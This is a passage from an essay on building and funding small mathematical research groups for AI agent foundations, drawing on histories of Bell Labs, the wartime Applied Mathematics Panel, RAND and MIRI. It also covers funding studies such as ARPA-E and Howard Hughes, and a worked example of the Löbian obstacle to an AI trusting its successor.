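A federation is the better choice when its divisions have questions that other divisions could help answer. Resolution's founders report that research on heuristic arguments, which tries to work out mechanistically what a model has learned, is producing conjectures in complexity theory that outside specialists might be able to settle. They also expect that some ideas from agent foundations could be applied to existing language models. If so, Resolution could give its theorists the kind of partner that Osterhout wanted for Rashevsky. A federation also makes sense when the work needs expensive engineering or security. In either case, it needs enough good directors to run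 the divisions.

Who controls hiring is the easiest early warning sign to check. Gillen plans to take on interns and junior researchers later, but the founding post rules out recruiting people who need substantial mentoring for now. If the team can hire them despite that restriction, its autonomy is real. One researcher has already written that Resolution withdrew an offer of an agent foundations post because the researcher's public political views might put off other recruits. Members of a large organisation share a reputation, which gives the centre an ongoing reason to overrule its directors.

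Another bad sign would be a year in which no division answered a question from another. The 2,560 pairs across divisions would then be adding nothing, and separate organisations would do as well. It would also be worrying if the bets grew more alike, or if administration left directors no time for research. Part of Resolution's grant depends on hiring success, so its funder should also watch for directors who fill posts to meet a target. Gillen has said in advance that his team expects to disagree at times with the priorities of other parts of the organisation, and that joining doesn't mean endorsing all of its work. Such open disagreement is healthy, and it would be worrying if it disappeared.

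An umbrella body suits established researchers who have their own agendas and co-authors, such as Wentworth and Lorell, who work as a pair on natural latents. The studies of dismissals and deaths suggest that such researchers lose little by having no distinguished colleagues nearby, provided they keep their co-authors. They mostly need a salary, someone to do the accounts and occasional weeks together. An umbrella body is also the safer choice when nobody has earned the authority to direct the others, because a director appointed too early may commit everyone to the wrong definitions.

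A body like this is a poor place for beginners, who would get an employer but no teachers. The first sign of trouble would be that members still spend months each year raising their own salaries, since the body exists largely to spare them that. Later signs are that members don't read one another's drafts, that no two of them have started anything together after a year, and that nobody has abandoned a line of work. A lone researcher can pursue a bad definition for a long time if no colleague has a stake in it. If these signs appear, three or four members who have found a shared problem can form a team inside the body, with one of them in charge, while the rest carry on alone. Closing the body or merging it with a larger one may not be necessary.

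## Recruiting and focusing mathematicians: the research manager

A research manager finds people for a group, turns vague needs into problems they can work on, introduces them to whoever can help, protects their time from other demands, and ends failing lines of work. Some research managers also do research. In many small groups nobody has this job, and its tasks fall to whoever is most bothered when they are neglected. Reviewers once compared MIRI's output to that of a bright but unsupervised graduate student, which is a criticism of both its mathematics and its management.

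Other jobs in and around a group can look similar to the research manager's. Suppose a theorist has spent six months on a definition of trust that keeps failing. The lead scientist, who knows the mathematics best, suggests another approach. A mentor helps the theorist learn from the failure. The funder's grant officer decides whether to renew the grant, and an administrator makes sure the theorist is paid in the meantime. The research manager asks whether the group should still be working on this question and whether someone elsewhere has already run into the same difficulty.

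One person can do several of these jobs, as Marschak did at Cowles and as the directors of a federation are meant to. But a mentor wants the student to finish, and a lead scientist often has a favourite approach, so both will find it hard to stop a line of research.

Between the 1920s and the 1950s, Thornton Fry, Warren Weaver, Mina Rees and John Williams managed mathematicians for organisations that wanted practical results. Like the famous theory groups, they are a biased sample, and they learned from one another. During the Second World War, Weaver ran a government panel of mathematicians with Fry as his deputy and Rees as his assistant, and Williams worked for it.

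### Fry's department at Bell Labs

Fry led the mathematicians at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. In *Industrial Mathematics*, Fry (1941) described the typical mathematician as someone who trusts a careful argument more than an experiment, rejects any argument with a gap in it, idealises, and generalises. Asked to solve *x*³ − 1 = 0, such a person solves *xⁿ* − 1 = 0. Asked about the twisting of a fibre that holds one small mirror in an electrical instrument, the mathematician studies a fibre with any number of mirrors, though the engineer sees no use for a second one. Fry thought these habits were invaluable to science but a poor basis for running a project, and concluded that a mathematician in industry should be a consultant.

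Engineers didn't have to consult his department, but any of them could, without asking permission beforehand or reporting afterwards. The Laboratories spread the department's cost over all their activities instead of charging it to particular jobs. Managers learned what the mathematicians had done almost entirely from engineers who volunteered their thanks.

Fry distrusted progress reports. A mathematician's colleagues can judge the value of the work better than its author can, he argued, so the reports are useful mainly because writing one makes people review what they have done. If managers put much weight on the reports, people start writing them to make a case for themselves, and their colleagues become jealous. He also opposed setting each year's pay by the money the work had earned, because that has almost nothing to do with how much insight it took. His own example of a valuable idea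 needed only school trigonometry. When equipment combines a voice tone with a high-frequency carrier wave, the result is

$$\cos A \cos B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(A - B) + \cos(A + B)\right]$$

which is two tones, one below the carrier's frequency and one above it. Each contains everything in the original, so engineers can send one and drop the other. According to Fry, this roughly doubled the number of long-distance calls a line could carry.

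Urgent work was a bigger danger to the mathematicians. Fry observed that in industry the urgent job always tends to displace the important one, and a mathematician assigned to next month's product is no longer available to anyone else. The company may then have turned "a good mathematician into a poor engineer".

Fry's advice is still the best short account of how hiring mathematicians goes wrong. Interviewers seldom misjudged mathematical ability, because general academic record is a good guide to it. Their mistake was excusing other weaknesses. When an applicant explained a problem incoherently, the interviewer blamed his own lack of mathematics. But a consultant spends much of the day explaining things to people who lack mathematics, so the applicant had failed the most relevant part of the interview. Most of the mathematicians then in industry had trained as physicists or engineers and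 taught themselves the mathematics. Fry guessed that there were about 150 in the country, and that industry would need about ten exceptional recruits a year.

Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory, joined the department in 1941. But its mathematicians couldn't answer every question. In 1928 a design department struggling with long calculations on complex numbers asked them for better methods, and according to *Computing Science Technical Report No. 99* they had no useful suggestions. About ten years later George Stibitz, one of the Laboratories' mathematicians, designed a telephone-relay machine that did this arithmetic.

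Most of this is Fry's account of his own department, which he had good reason to present well. His system also depended on a building full of engineers who came to the department with questions. A small theory group has no such visitors, so its manager has to go out and find the questions.

### Weaver's panel and the problem of the wasted shells

Weaver, who had funded Rashevsky before the war, did this on a national scale through the Applied Mathematics Panel. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* recounts that the panel was founded in late 1942 and worked through contracts with outside groups such as the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The armed services supplied the problems. The panel began more than 200 studies before it closed in 1946, according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

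The best of these problems began as a complaint from a naval officer, Captain Garret Schuyler. W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Columbia group, later recalled their conversation in 1943. The Navy compared two kinds of shell by firing a predetermined number of rounds, sometimes thousands. Schuyler thought this was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the result after a few hundred.

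Wallis and Milton Friedman turned the complaint into a mathematical question by asking whether a test whose length depends on its results could do better than the best test with a fixed number of rounds. They made some progress, saw that they needed a stronger mathematician, and took the question to Abraham Wald, who had earlier helped Haavelmo with his essay. Wald was sceptical at first, but within days he had the main idea of what became sequential analysis.

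It is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose a good batch of shells fails with probability $p_0$ and a bad batch with probability $p_1$. After *n* rounds with *f* failures, the tester works out how much more probable those results would be if the batch were bad:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{f} \left(\frac{1 - p_1}{1 - p_0}\right)^{n - f}$$

If the Navy accepts a risk α of rejecting a good batch and β of accepting a bad one, the tester rejects the batch once Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts it once Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise fires again. With failure rates of 10 percent for a good batch and 30 percent for a bad one, and risks of 5 percent each, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Each failure multiplies Λ by 3 and each success multiplies it by 7/9, so three failures in a row are enough to reject the batch and twelve successes in a row to accept it. On average, this test needs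 roughly half as many rounds as one with a fixed sample size.

Wallis did most of a research manager's work here. He listened to someone with a need, identified the general question behind it, and gave that question to the right person. Weaver had built the organisation that let a naval officer bring his complaint to a statistician.

Marshall Stone, a Harvard mathematician who was president of the American Mathematical Society in 1943 and 1944, objected to how Weaver ran the panel. According to Larry Owens's 1989 history of the panel, Stone thought that leading mathematicians had too little say in the war work. Weaver answered that the work needed people who could cooperate under pressure, which excluded many good mathematicians, among them the "dreamy moonchildren".

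Stone had a point, because whoever sets the question largely determines what the answer can be. If Wallis had asked Wald only how many rounds the Navy should fire at its next trial, the answer would have been forgotten. Weaver's hiring policy made sense in a war but would be bad for a group that needs new concepts, because some of the people who invent them are moonchildren. A manager who hires one has to do the explaining that Fry expected mathematicians to do themselves.

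### Rees at the Navy and Williams at RAND

Rees's doctoral thesis, according to Agnes Scott College, was on division algebras, a subject far from naval gunnery. In MacTutor's *Mina Rees*, she says her years as Weaver's assistant introduced her to unfamiliar fields and the people in them, and taught her how universities and the government worked. After the war, the Navy asked her to lead mathematics at its new Office of Naval Research, which funded university research.

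She wasn't sure that mathematicians would want military money in peacetime, so she travelled the country and asked them. The resulting programme, she recalls in *The computing program of the Office of Naval Research, 1946-1953*, covered pure as well as applied mathematics, statistics and computer development. ATD's *Research in human relations and training* (1950), which describes the Office's contracts, promises scientists the freedom to initiate, explore, teach and publish.

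Rees was officially a grant officer, and the people she paid worked for someone else. But she also did a research manager's work by finding people, connecting fields and deciding what kinds of problem the programme would cover. The IEEE Computer Society credits her with strengthening mathematics departments throughout the country and with an important part in the government's early support for computers. This tribute leaves out her most debatable decision. The Whirlwind computer at MIT kept growing more expensive, her branch came to doubt that it was worth the money, and the Navy cut its support. Rees's doubts were reasonable given the costs, but Whirlwind survived because the Air Force judged it differently and took over the funding. Its engineers went on to develop magnetic-core memory, which computers used for the next twenty years, and the American air-defence network grew out of the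 project.

Williams ran the mathematics division at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the Air Force. He recruited through people he knew from the war, and he was willing to buy small amounts of a great mathematician's time. In a letter of December 1947, he offered John von Neumann $200 a month and explained that RAND was bidding only for the ideas that came to von Neumann while shaving. William Poundstone reproduces the letter in *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992). Three years later, when RAND was planning a new building, Williams wrote a memo arguing for corridors around courtyards so that people from different divisions would often meet by chance.

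The Air Force wanted help with bombing, air defence and the choice of weapons. Williams's mathematicians treated many of these questions as games between two opponents, and then took the mathematics well beyond what the Air Force had asked for. Lloyd Shapley, later a Nobel laureate in economics, developed much of the theory of cooperative games there. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran the experiment that became the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each act in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The Air Force got less from game theory than it had hoped. Williams admitted as much in *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), his popular introduction to the subject, writing that the theory's greatest contribution so far was perhaps the general orientation it gave to people with overcomplicated problems. Economists and biologists later used the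 theory to settle questions in their own fields.

All four managers could talk to people who already had a problem. Agent foundations has no equivalent of Captain Schuyler, because the systems it is meant for don't exist yet. The nearest substitutes are people who train and test current models, and a manager should regularly bring their complaints to the theorists.

### How much discretion a manager should have

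These stories can't show whether one person's judgement is better than a committee's, but there is some numerical evidence from ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy technology. It hires technical experts as programme directors. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), they serve renewable three-year terms and may recommend projects without strictly following reviewers' scores. Outside reviewers still score every full proposal, so researchers can compare the directors' choices with the projects that scored highest.

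Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, made this comparison for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. For each programme, they checked which proposals would have been selected if the agency had funded the same number but chosen those with the highest average review scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55 percent would not have been selected this way. If the directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69 percent, so they took the reviews into account but did not strictly follow them.

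The directors were especially willing to back a proposal that one reviewer loved. An extra point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points. An extra point in the lowest score made no clear difference once the highest was taken into account. The directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even among proposals with the same average score. That result is weaker than it looks, because the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews and Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words. Even if none of the 15 mattered, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one would pass as strict a test as "creative" did.

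Projects that the directors funded despite low average scores did about as well as the others on publications, patents and commercial progress. But with only 165 projects, the comparison is imprecise. The low-scoring projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The comparison also can't show what the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have achieved. Goldstein and Kearney add that five or six years is too short to judge technology of this kind.

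*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) found the opposite for young scientists. In a prestigious fellowship programme at the US National Institutes of Health, reviewers' judgements predicted good science and later independence better than staff discretion did. A fellowship programme tries to pick people who will do well in an established field, where reviewers know what doing well looks like, whereas ARPA-E looks for ideas that most of a field may be wrong about. A foundational theory group is closer to ARPA-E's position, although neither study included any theorists.

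A manager of a small group should probably collect other people's opinions but be free to overrule them, particularly when one good judge is enthusiastic. Rees's office worked much like this. According to Goldstein and Kearney, peer review of American grant proposals goes back to managers in Rees's office who, when a proposal was at the edge of their competence, posted a copy to a colleague and then telephoned. A fixed term usefully limits this power, because a manager with bad judgement eventually leaves.

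### Turning a worry into a theorem

Translation is the hardest of the manager's tasks to picture. In agent foundations, for example, the manager might have to translate the worry that an AI system will build a more capable successor that won't keep the original system's goals.

This could happen because the system doesn't know what its goals are, fails to write them down correctly, or can't tell whether its successor reasons soundly. A manager has to choose one of these problems to focus on, and there is a good case for the last. If the system knows its goal perfectly and has the successor's complete source code but still can't trust the successor, the problem is more fundamental than a programming mistake.

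Now the worry needs a precise form. Let the agent follow a simple rule, which is to take an action only after proving in some formal system *T* that the action is safe. It is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule with the same system *T* but runs faster, and so will find proofs that the agent can't. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove that it is safe. It can't foresee what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action *b* only after proving that *b* is safe. To complete its own proof, then, it needs to show for every *b* that

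$$T \vdash \Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$$

where ⊢ stands for "proves" and □ for "*T* can prove that". In words, if *T* can prove that an action is safe, then it is safe.

It would be odd for the agent to doubt this, since it relies on *T* for everything it does. But by Löb's theorem, which led the agent in the first section to settle for five dollars, *T* can prove such a statement only if it can already prove that *b* is safe. The agent needs the statement for every *b*, so *T* would have to prove that every action is safe, including poisoning the water supply. If *T* also proves that poisoning the water supply is unsafe, it is inconsistent and proves everything. An agent with a consistent proof system therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Nate Soares (2018), in an update on MIRI's research, lists the early statement of this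 "Löbian obstacle" among the institute's contributions.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system. The successor may be faster, but it can prove less. Let $T_1$ be ordinary arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$, which can approve one that uses $T_3$. The fifth successor uses ordinary arithmetic and has no assumption left to give up.

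The manager can now write down what would count as a solution:

1. The agent can approve a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own, and the argument works as well for the hundredth generation as for the first.
2. It rejects a successor whose goal someone has changed. Without this condition, a rule that approved everything would pass.
3. It doesn't have to work out in advance every action the successor will take, because then a cleverer successor would be no use.
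4. It never leads the agent to approve an action that it can prove is unsafe.
5. Some version of it still works when the agent has probabilities instead of proofs.

The same page should list what the translation left out. No real AI system proves that its actions are safe before it takes them, nobody has defined "safe", and the example assumed that the agent knows its own goal. Each of these choices made the mathematics easier, which is what Linderstrøm-Lang complained of in Rashevsky's work. The fifth condition is meant to make the theorists undo one of them. Even a complete solution would show only that an agent's trust in its own kind of reasoning needn't stop it from passing on its goals, not that a trained neural network will pass them on.

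The manager should also write down in advance when the work will stop. If someone other than the inventor has checked that a construction meets the first four conditions, the theorists should move on to the fifth. If someone proves that no construction can meet them all, the group has a publishable result and must decide which condition to weaken. The group should also stop if every new idea works only by dropping the third condition, or if the obstacle comes from demanding proof and doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities.

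The actual history shows why the rules matter. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a way of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. A reasoner that uses it can trust its own future beliefs in a limited sense, which was progress on the fifth condition. Two years later Soares reported that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem. He said a paper would describe it soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Other people can't use a solution, or safely stop looking for one, until they can read it.

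Some lines of work neither succeed nor fail, and then the question is how much a silence means. Suppose that one line in ten is fruitful, and that a fruitful line gives some encouraging sign in any given month with probability *s*. After *m* months without a sign, the chance that the line is fruitful is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-s)^m}{0.1\,(1-s)^m + 0.9}$$

If good lines show some progress every six months or so (*s* = 1/6), six months without any cut the chance that a line is good from 10 percent to under 4. If they show progress only every two years (*s* = 1/24), the chance is still about 8 percent, and the group has learned very little. Haavelmo spent two years on his essay. So before a line begins, the manager should ask the theorist what they expect to see, and by when, if the idea is right. The answer will often be wrong, but it gives them something specific to debate later.

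### Finding people

A manager can meet candidates at a workshop, bring them in on a fellowship, or pay them to try a piece of real work. A workshop is cheap and lets the group meet many people over a few days. MIRI hired Fallenstein and Soares in 2014 after both had come to its workshops. Soares had been a software engineer at Google, so Fry's remark about where good mathematicians come from still held. A fellowship gives the group longer to assess someone, but Dovetail's fellows need about six of their ten weeks to get oriented, which leaves about four to see what they can do.

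A trial project can be shorter if the manager chooses the task well. For the successor problem, the manager might pay a candidate for a month to find a rule that meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, and then to explain the failure to a group member who works on something else. The explanation tests the ability that Fry's interviewers forgot to test.

Using more than one selection method helps because good candidates are rare. Suppose that ten of 100 applicants would do well, and that a workshop passes 80 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. Then 8 good candidates and 18 weak ones pass, so fewer than a third of those who pass are good. If a trial project is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the workshop's, an average of 6.4 good candidates and 3.6 weak ones remain, so 64 percent are good. However, the two stages together reject more than three of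 the ten good candidates. If the same person judges both stages by the same preferences, the second stage repeats the errors of the first.

Theory groups used to be able to select candidates partly by their published papers. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that AI models can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human help, so a list of papers no longer shows what its author can do. They want mathematics departments to hire based on sustained contact with candidates instead, through talks, discussion, oral examination and joint work. A theory group that uses trial projects already does this, and can also see how a candidate uses AI.

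Deciding how similar the recruits should be is harder. For a long time, MIRI required what Soares called an "extremely close fit" on research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and approaches will prove fruitful. In 2018 it relaxed the requirement somewhat, though recruits still had to be fairly close on taste. Soares explained that the next steps were clearer in the institute's new projects, which involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, than in its agent foundations work. People with different instincts could therefore contribute, and MIRI began to look for good engineers as well as what he called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician.

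The reasoning is sound, and it also explains the older policy. If a group has no experiments or outside users to reveal its mistakes, only shared taste can keep it on course. But shared taste can be mistaken, and then nobody in the group will notice. In late 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's new projects had largely failed too. Their failure is little evidence about the hiring policy, since a project can fail with any staff, but it does suggest that the clear signs were less reliable than they had seemed.

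A compromise is to require agreement about what the problem is and welcome disagreement about how to solve it. Everyone working on the successor problem should accept the five conditions or be able to say which is wrong. One of them can be a logician, another a probabilist, and a third can train small networks to see whether anything like the obstacle appears. For close decisions, the ARPA-E directors' habit suggests hiring a candidate if one member is enthusiastic and willing to work with them, even if the others are lukewarm, though nobody has tested this rule on hiring.

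Resolution's preference for experienced researchers makes this choice more important. Experienced people need less of a manager's time and can start at once. But their taste is already formed, so a group that hires them will get little variety beyond what it chose at the start.

### The mathematicians who are thinking of leaving

There may soon be many more candidates. In October 2026 three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics at nearly 60 institutions, mostly American. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9 percent had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Of those who answered a question about jobs, 76.3 percent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job. About 81 percent had considered changing their plans because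 of AI, and 8 percent had already decided to.

The respondents volunteered, so they don't represent young mathematicians in general, and the most worried may have been the most willing to reply. The main question was also only whether their chance of staying had gone up or down over the previous couple of months, so someone who went from 95 percent sure of staying to 90 percent counts the same as someone who has given up. Still, Fry thought American industry needed ten exceptional mathematicians a year, and agent foundations needs fewer. If even a few percent of these young mathematicians leave and one in ten of those is suitable, a small group could fill its posts.

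The survey also found that 77 percent of respondents felt less motivated to do mathematical research, a result Romero (2026) highlights in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. About 55 percent disliked using AI in their research, and 31 percent liked it. A mathematician who is leaving because machines now prove the theorems will be no happier in a theory group that hands its proofs to machines. A manager can honestly tell such a person that choosing the right definition is still a large part of the job, but shouldn't promise that this will last. Some respondents had also stopped talking about unfinished work because they feared a colleague would give the problem to an AI model and solve it first. That habit would ruin a group of five, and the simplest defence is a rule on shared credit that everybody knows from the first day.

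Small nonprofits will have to compete with AI companies for mathematicians. *AI in mathematics 2026*, an essay by a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid, reports that one mathematician won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and left academia for OpenAI on the same day. A theory group probably can't outbid OpenAI, but it can ask a busy mathematician for a little of their time, as Williams did with von Neumann.

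### Whether a small group should pay for a manager

MATS, an AI safety training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, already employs research managers in Berkeley and London. They meet the researchers regularly, plan projects with them, help them talk to their mentors and notice when somebody is in trouble. One of them describes having to work out in half an hour what a person is thinking but not saying. In its job notice *Research Manager* (2026), MATS asks for two to five years' experience in management, research, policy or mentoring, and offers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley.

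This job is narrower than Wallis's. The mentors at MATS supply much of the direction, and the notice says managers should drive projects "from conception to completion" but doesn't mention any power to end one. That suits a training programme, because beginners learn a good deal from finishing something, but a theory group needs a manager who can also say that a project isn't worth completing.

Researchers at MATS estimate on average that they get 18 percent more done because of research management. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, points out that with about six researchers each, a manager would then add as much as one extra researcher:

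$$6 \times 0.18 = 1.08$$

He calls it plausible but not obvious that the estimates can be taken at face value. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and nobody compared the managed researchers with similar ones who had no manager. MATS researchers are also mostly newcomers, who probably gain more from such help than someone like Garrabrant would.

Even at face value, the figure means a manager adds the equivalent of only 0.9 of a researcher to a group of five, so a full-time manager on a researcher's salary wouldn't quite pay for themselves through productivity alone. A half-time post makes more sense, held by a member who likes the work or by someone shared with a neighbouring group. But the estimate leaves out the manager's most valuable contribution. If a manager persuades two people to abandon a hopeless definition a year early, the group gains two years of work,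 but nobody would report that as getting more done.

### Focus without closing down exploration

Theorists who want curiosity to guide the field would object that a manager who writes down five conditions and a stopping date may entrench today's confusions. Three cases support them. Haavelmo dropped one of his topics and chose a better one without a manager telling him to. Soares found his solution to the successor problem while working mainly on other things. Rees had evidence and good judgement, but her branch still tried to cut Whirlwind's funding.

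But Wald's case suggests the opposite. He hadn't been working towards sequential analysis until a naval officer's complaint reached him through two people who knew how to state it, and the result was a new branch of statistics. A question from outside can lead a mathematician to work that curiosity wouldn't have, as long as it is general enough and leaves the method open. In Fry's experience, urgent jobs also crowded out fundamental work, so a manager who keeps those jobs away gives people more time to explore.

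The objection is strongest in a group's first months, when members can't yet tell a good problem from a bad one. During that time the manager should mostly introduce people and collect worries, and set no stopping dates. Once two members want to work on the same question, it is worth writing down what an answer would look like.

After that, a group of five could follow a monthly routine like this one. It draws on the cases above, but nobody has tried it as a whole.

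In the first week, someone from outside spends half a day with the group and describes a problem from their own work, perhaps a test result that nobody at their laboratory can interpret. The manager then writes a page that states the problem, what would count as an answer, and what the statement leaves out, but nobody in the group has to work on the problem.

For the next two weeks the manager schedules nothing and asks for no reports. Each member spends at least one of those weeks on anything they like, without having to justify it. The manager answers the funder's emails, turns away urgent requests and introduces one member to somebody outside the group who might know something useful.

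In the last week of the month, the group spends half a day trying to use or break one member's latest definition, led by someone other than its author. The manager also talks to each person alone for an hour and writes the notes, so that nobody has to make a case for themselves on paper. Altogether this takes each member about nine hours a month, or 6 percent of their working time.

Every three months the manager compares each line of work with what its author expected to see by then, and may end it. The author can appeal by finding one colleague willing to spend a week on it. This copies the ARPA-E directors' preference for proposals with a champion, and if the champion is wrong, the group loses at most a week. For every line of work that ends, the manager keeps a page recording the reason and what would make it worth reopening. In 1928, Bell Labs' mathematicians could not answer a request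 from the design department, but the request became worth another look once one of them started building calculators out of relays.

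## Securing money, a host and a publication policy

A group that may lose all its funding after a year will choose different problems from the start. Its members have to apply for more money after nine or ten months, and few new definitions of agency will have proved useful by then. A manager can still drop a failing line of work after three months, because the theorist can then try another.

### How long a grant has to be

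Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models this choice over two periods. In each period, a researcher can repeat a familiar approach with a known chance of success or explore a new one whose chance is unknown. The new approach is less likely to work at first. If it works, the researcher learns that it is better than the familiar one and stays with it, and if it fails, the researcher returns to the familiar one.

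Suppose a safe project pays 1 in each period, in whatever unit the funder values. A new project has a 30 percent chance of success, and if it succeeds it pays 2.5 in both periods. If it fails, it pays nothing in the first period and the researcher returns to the safe project for the second. Exploring is then worth

$$0.3 \times (2.5 + 2.5) + 0.7 \times (0 + 1) = 2.2$$

on average, against 2 for playing safe. But a funder who reviews the work after one period compares an average of 0.75 with a certain 1, and stops the new project. Researchers who expect such a review won't start it.

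With more periods, exploring becomes attractive at much longer odds. If the new project succeeds with probability *p* and the grant lasts *T* periods, exploring is worth $2.5pT + (1-p)(T-1)$ and playing safe is worth *T*. Exploring is therefore at least as good when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1 + 1.5T}$$

| Periods the grant covers | Lowest chance of success worth trying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% |
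| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 6% |

A period here is the time it takes to find out whether an idea works, which may be much longer than a year. If a definition of trust takes two years to test, a two-year grant covers one period, and the theorist should try it only if its chance of success is at least 40 percent. A five-year grant lowers the threshold to 21 percent. These figures probably make short grants look better than they are, because they assume that a successful idea brings benefits from the start, and a good definition may bring none until other people begin to use it.

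So far the researcher and the funder have wanted the same thing. Manso was mainly interested in the case where the funder can't see whether the researcher is exploring, repeating what already works or doing very little. Paying for early success is then a mistake, because the familiar approach is more likely to succeed early. The best contract tolerates early failure and pays well for later success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Even someone who fails twice may earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails, according to a summary in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Incentives for Innovation* (2008). The summary gives academic tenure as an example of protection against early failure.

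Timely feedback is essential in the model, so it doesn't imply that funders should leave researchers alone. A researcher who never learns that an idea has failed will never drop it. The funder also has to commit to the long-term contract in advance. The threat of dismissal could help or hurt, because it discourages idleness but also pushes people towards conventional work. For a theory group, this suggests a frank annual review that cannot end the grant.

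In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea on people running a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy of selling sour, expensive, green lemonade in the business district. The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap, pink lemonade by the school, but participants could not find it by making small adjustments. One group received a fixed wage, one received 50% of its profits from all rounds, and one received 50% of its profits from only the last ten rounds, so early failures did not reduce that group's pay.

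In the third group, 80 percent finished in the best location, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those who shared in all their profits. People on the fixed wage explored a lot, but less systematically. Only 55 percent kept careful records, compared with 82 percent of the third group.

Two more groups had the third group's contract, but the experimenters warned them that the game would stop after ten rounds if their profits were too low. In the group that received only this warning, the share who found the best location fell to 45 percent. In the other group, the experimenters also promised a payment to anyone whose game stopped early, and the share was 65 percent.

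A session lasted about an hour and paid $24 on average, and a better strategy was certain to exist, whereas theorists have no such assurance. Still, the experimenters set the contracts themselves, so this is cleaner evidence about incentives than any comparison of real grants. The last result is the most useful for a founder, because a group that can't get a guarantee against closure may be able to get a promise of money if it closes.

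### Howard Hughes investigators and their failures

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best evidence from working scientists. It compares two ways of funding American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly fund projects, with short review cycles and deliverables that applicants define in advance, and they rarely renew funding after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds people for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at their first review. Those it doesn't renew get about two more years of reduced support while they look for other funding.

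The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks scientists who are already doing very well, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would show little about the effect of an appointment. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated each scientist's probability of appointment from their record, then gave more weight to the prize-winners with higher probabilities. They also compared changes in output instead of levels. For example, if the investigators had gone from two top papers a year to five while the weighted comparison group went from two to four, they would have attributed one extra top paper a year to the appointment.

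After their appointment, the investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier paper, after adjusting for age. Their subjects also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring.

The rise in flops matters most for the argument, because if Howard Hughes had just picked scientists who were about to get better, only their hits should have increased. People who take bigger risks should have more of both. But so should people who publish more of everything, and the 35 percent rise in flops is close to the 39 percent rise in papers. The near doubling of top papers is harder to explain by publishing more.

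The study can't separate the effect of patience from that of other things the institute provides, such as more money and a famous name, both of which can attract good students. The weighting only balances what a scientist's record shows, and the institute's judges may have known about promising unpublished experiments. A biologist can also usually tell when an experiment has failed, while a theorist can work on a bad definition for years without noticing. A theory group that copies the five-year terms therefore needs a better source of feedback than most laboratories do.

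### How MIRI gave up its own team

A host can also shut down a group that has enough money. MIRI has changed direction often, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounted in early 2024. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned about the risks of AI. In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus.

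That lasted about four years. In 2017 MIRI started a new research programme, which grew out of work that Fallenstein had begun in about 2015. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later explained that the researchers wanted to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, with a form of optimisation that people could understand from the start. Agent foundations continued, but MIRI's leaders had shifted their hopes to the new programme.

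By December 2019 MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results, though it still saw steady progress. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. This was partly because they thought the field was working to a deadline and that slow progress was no better than none. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

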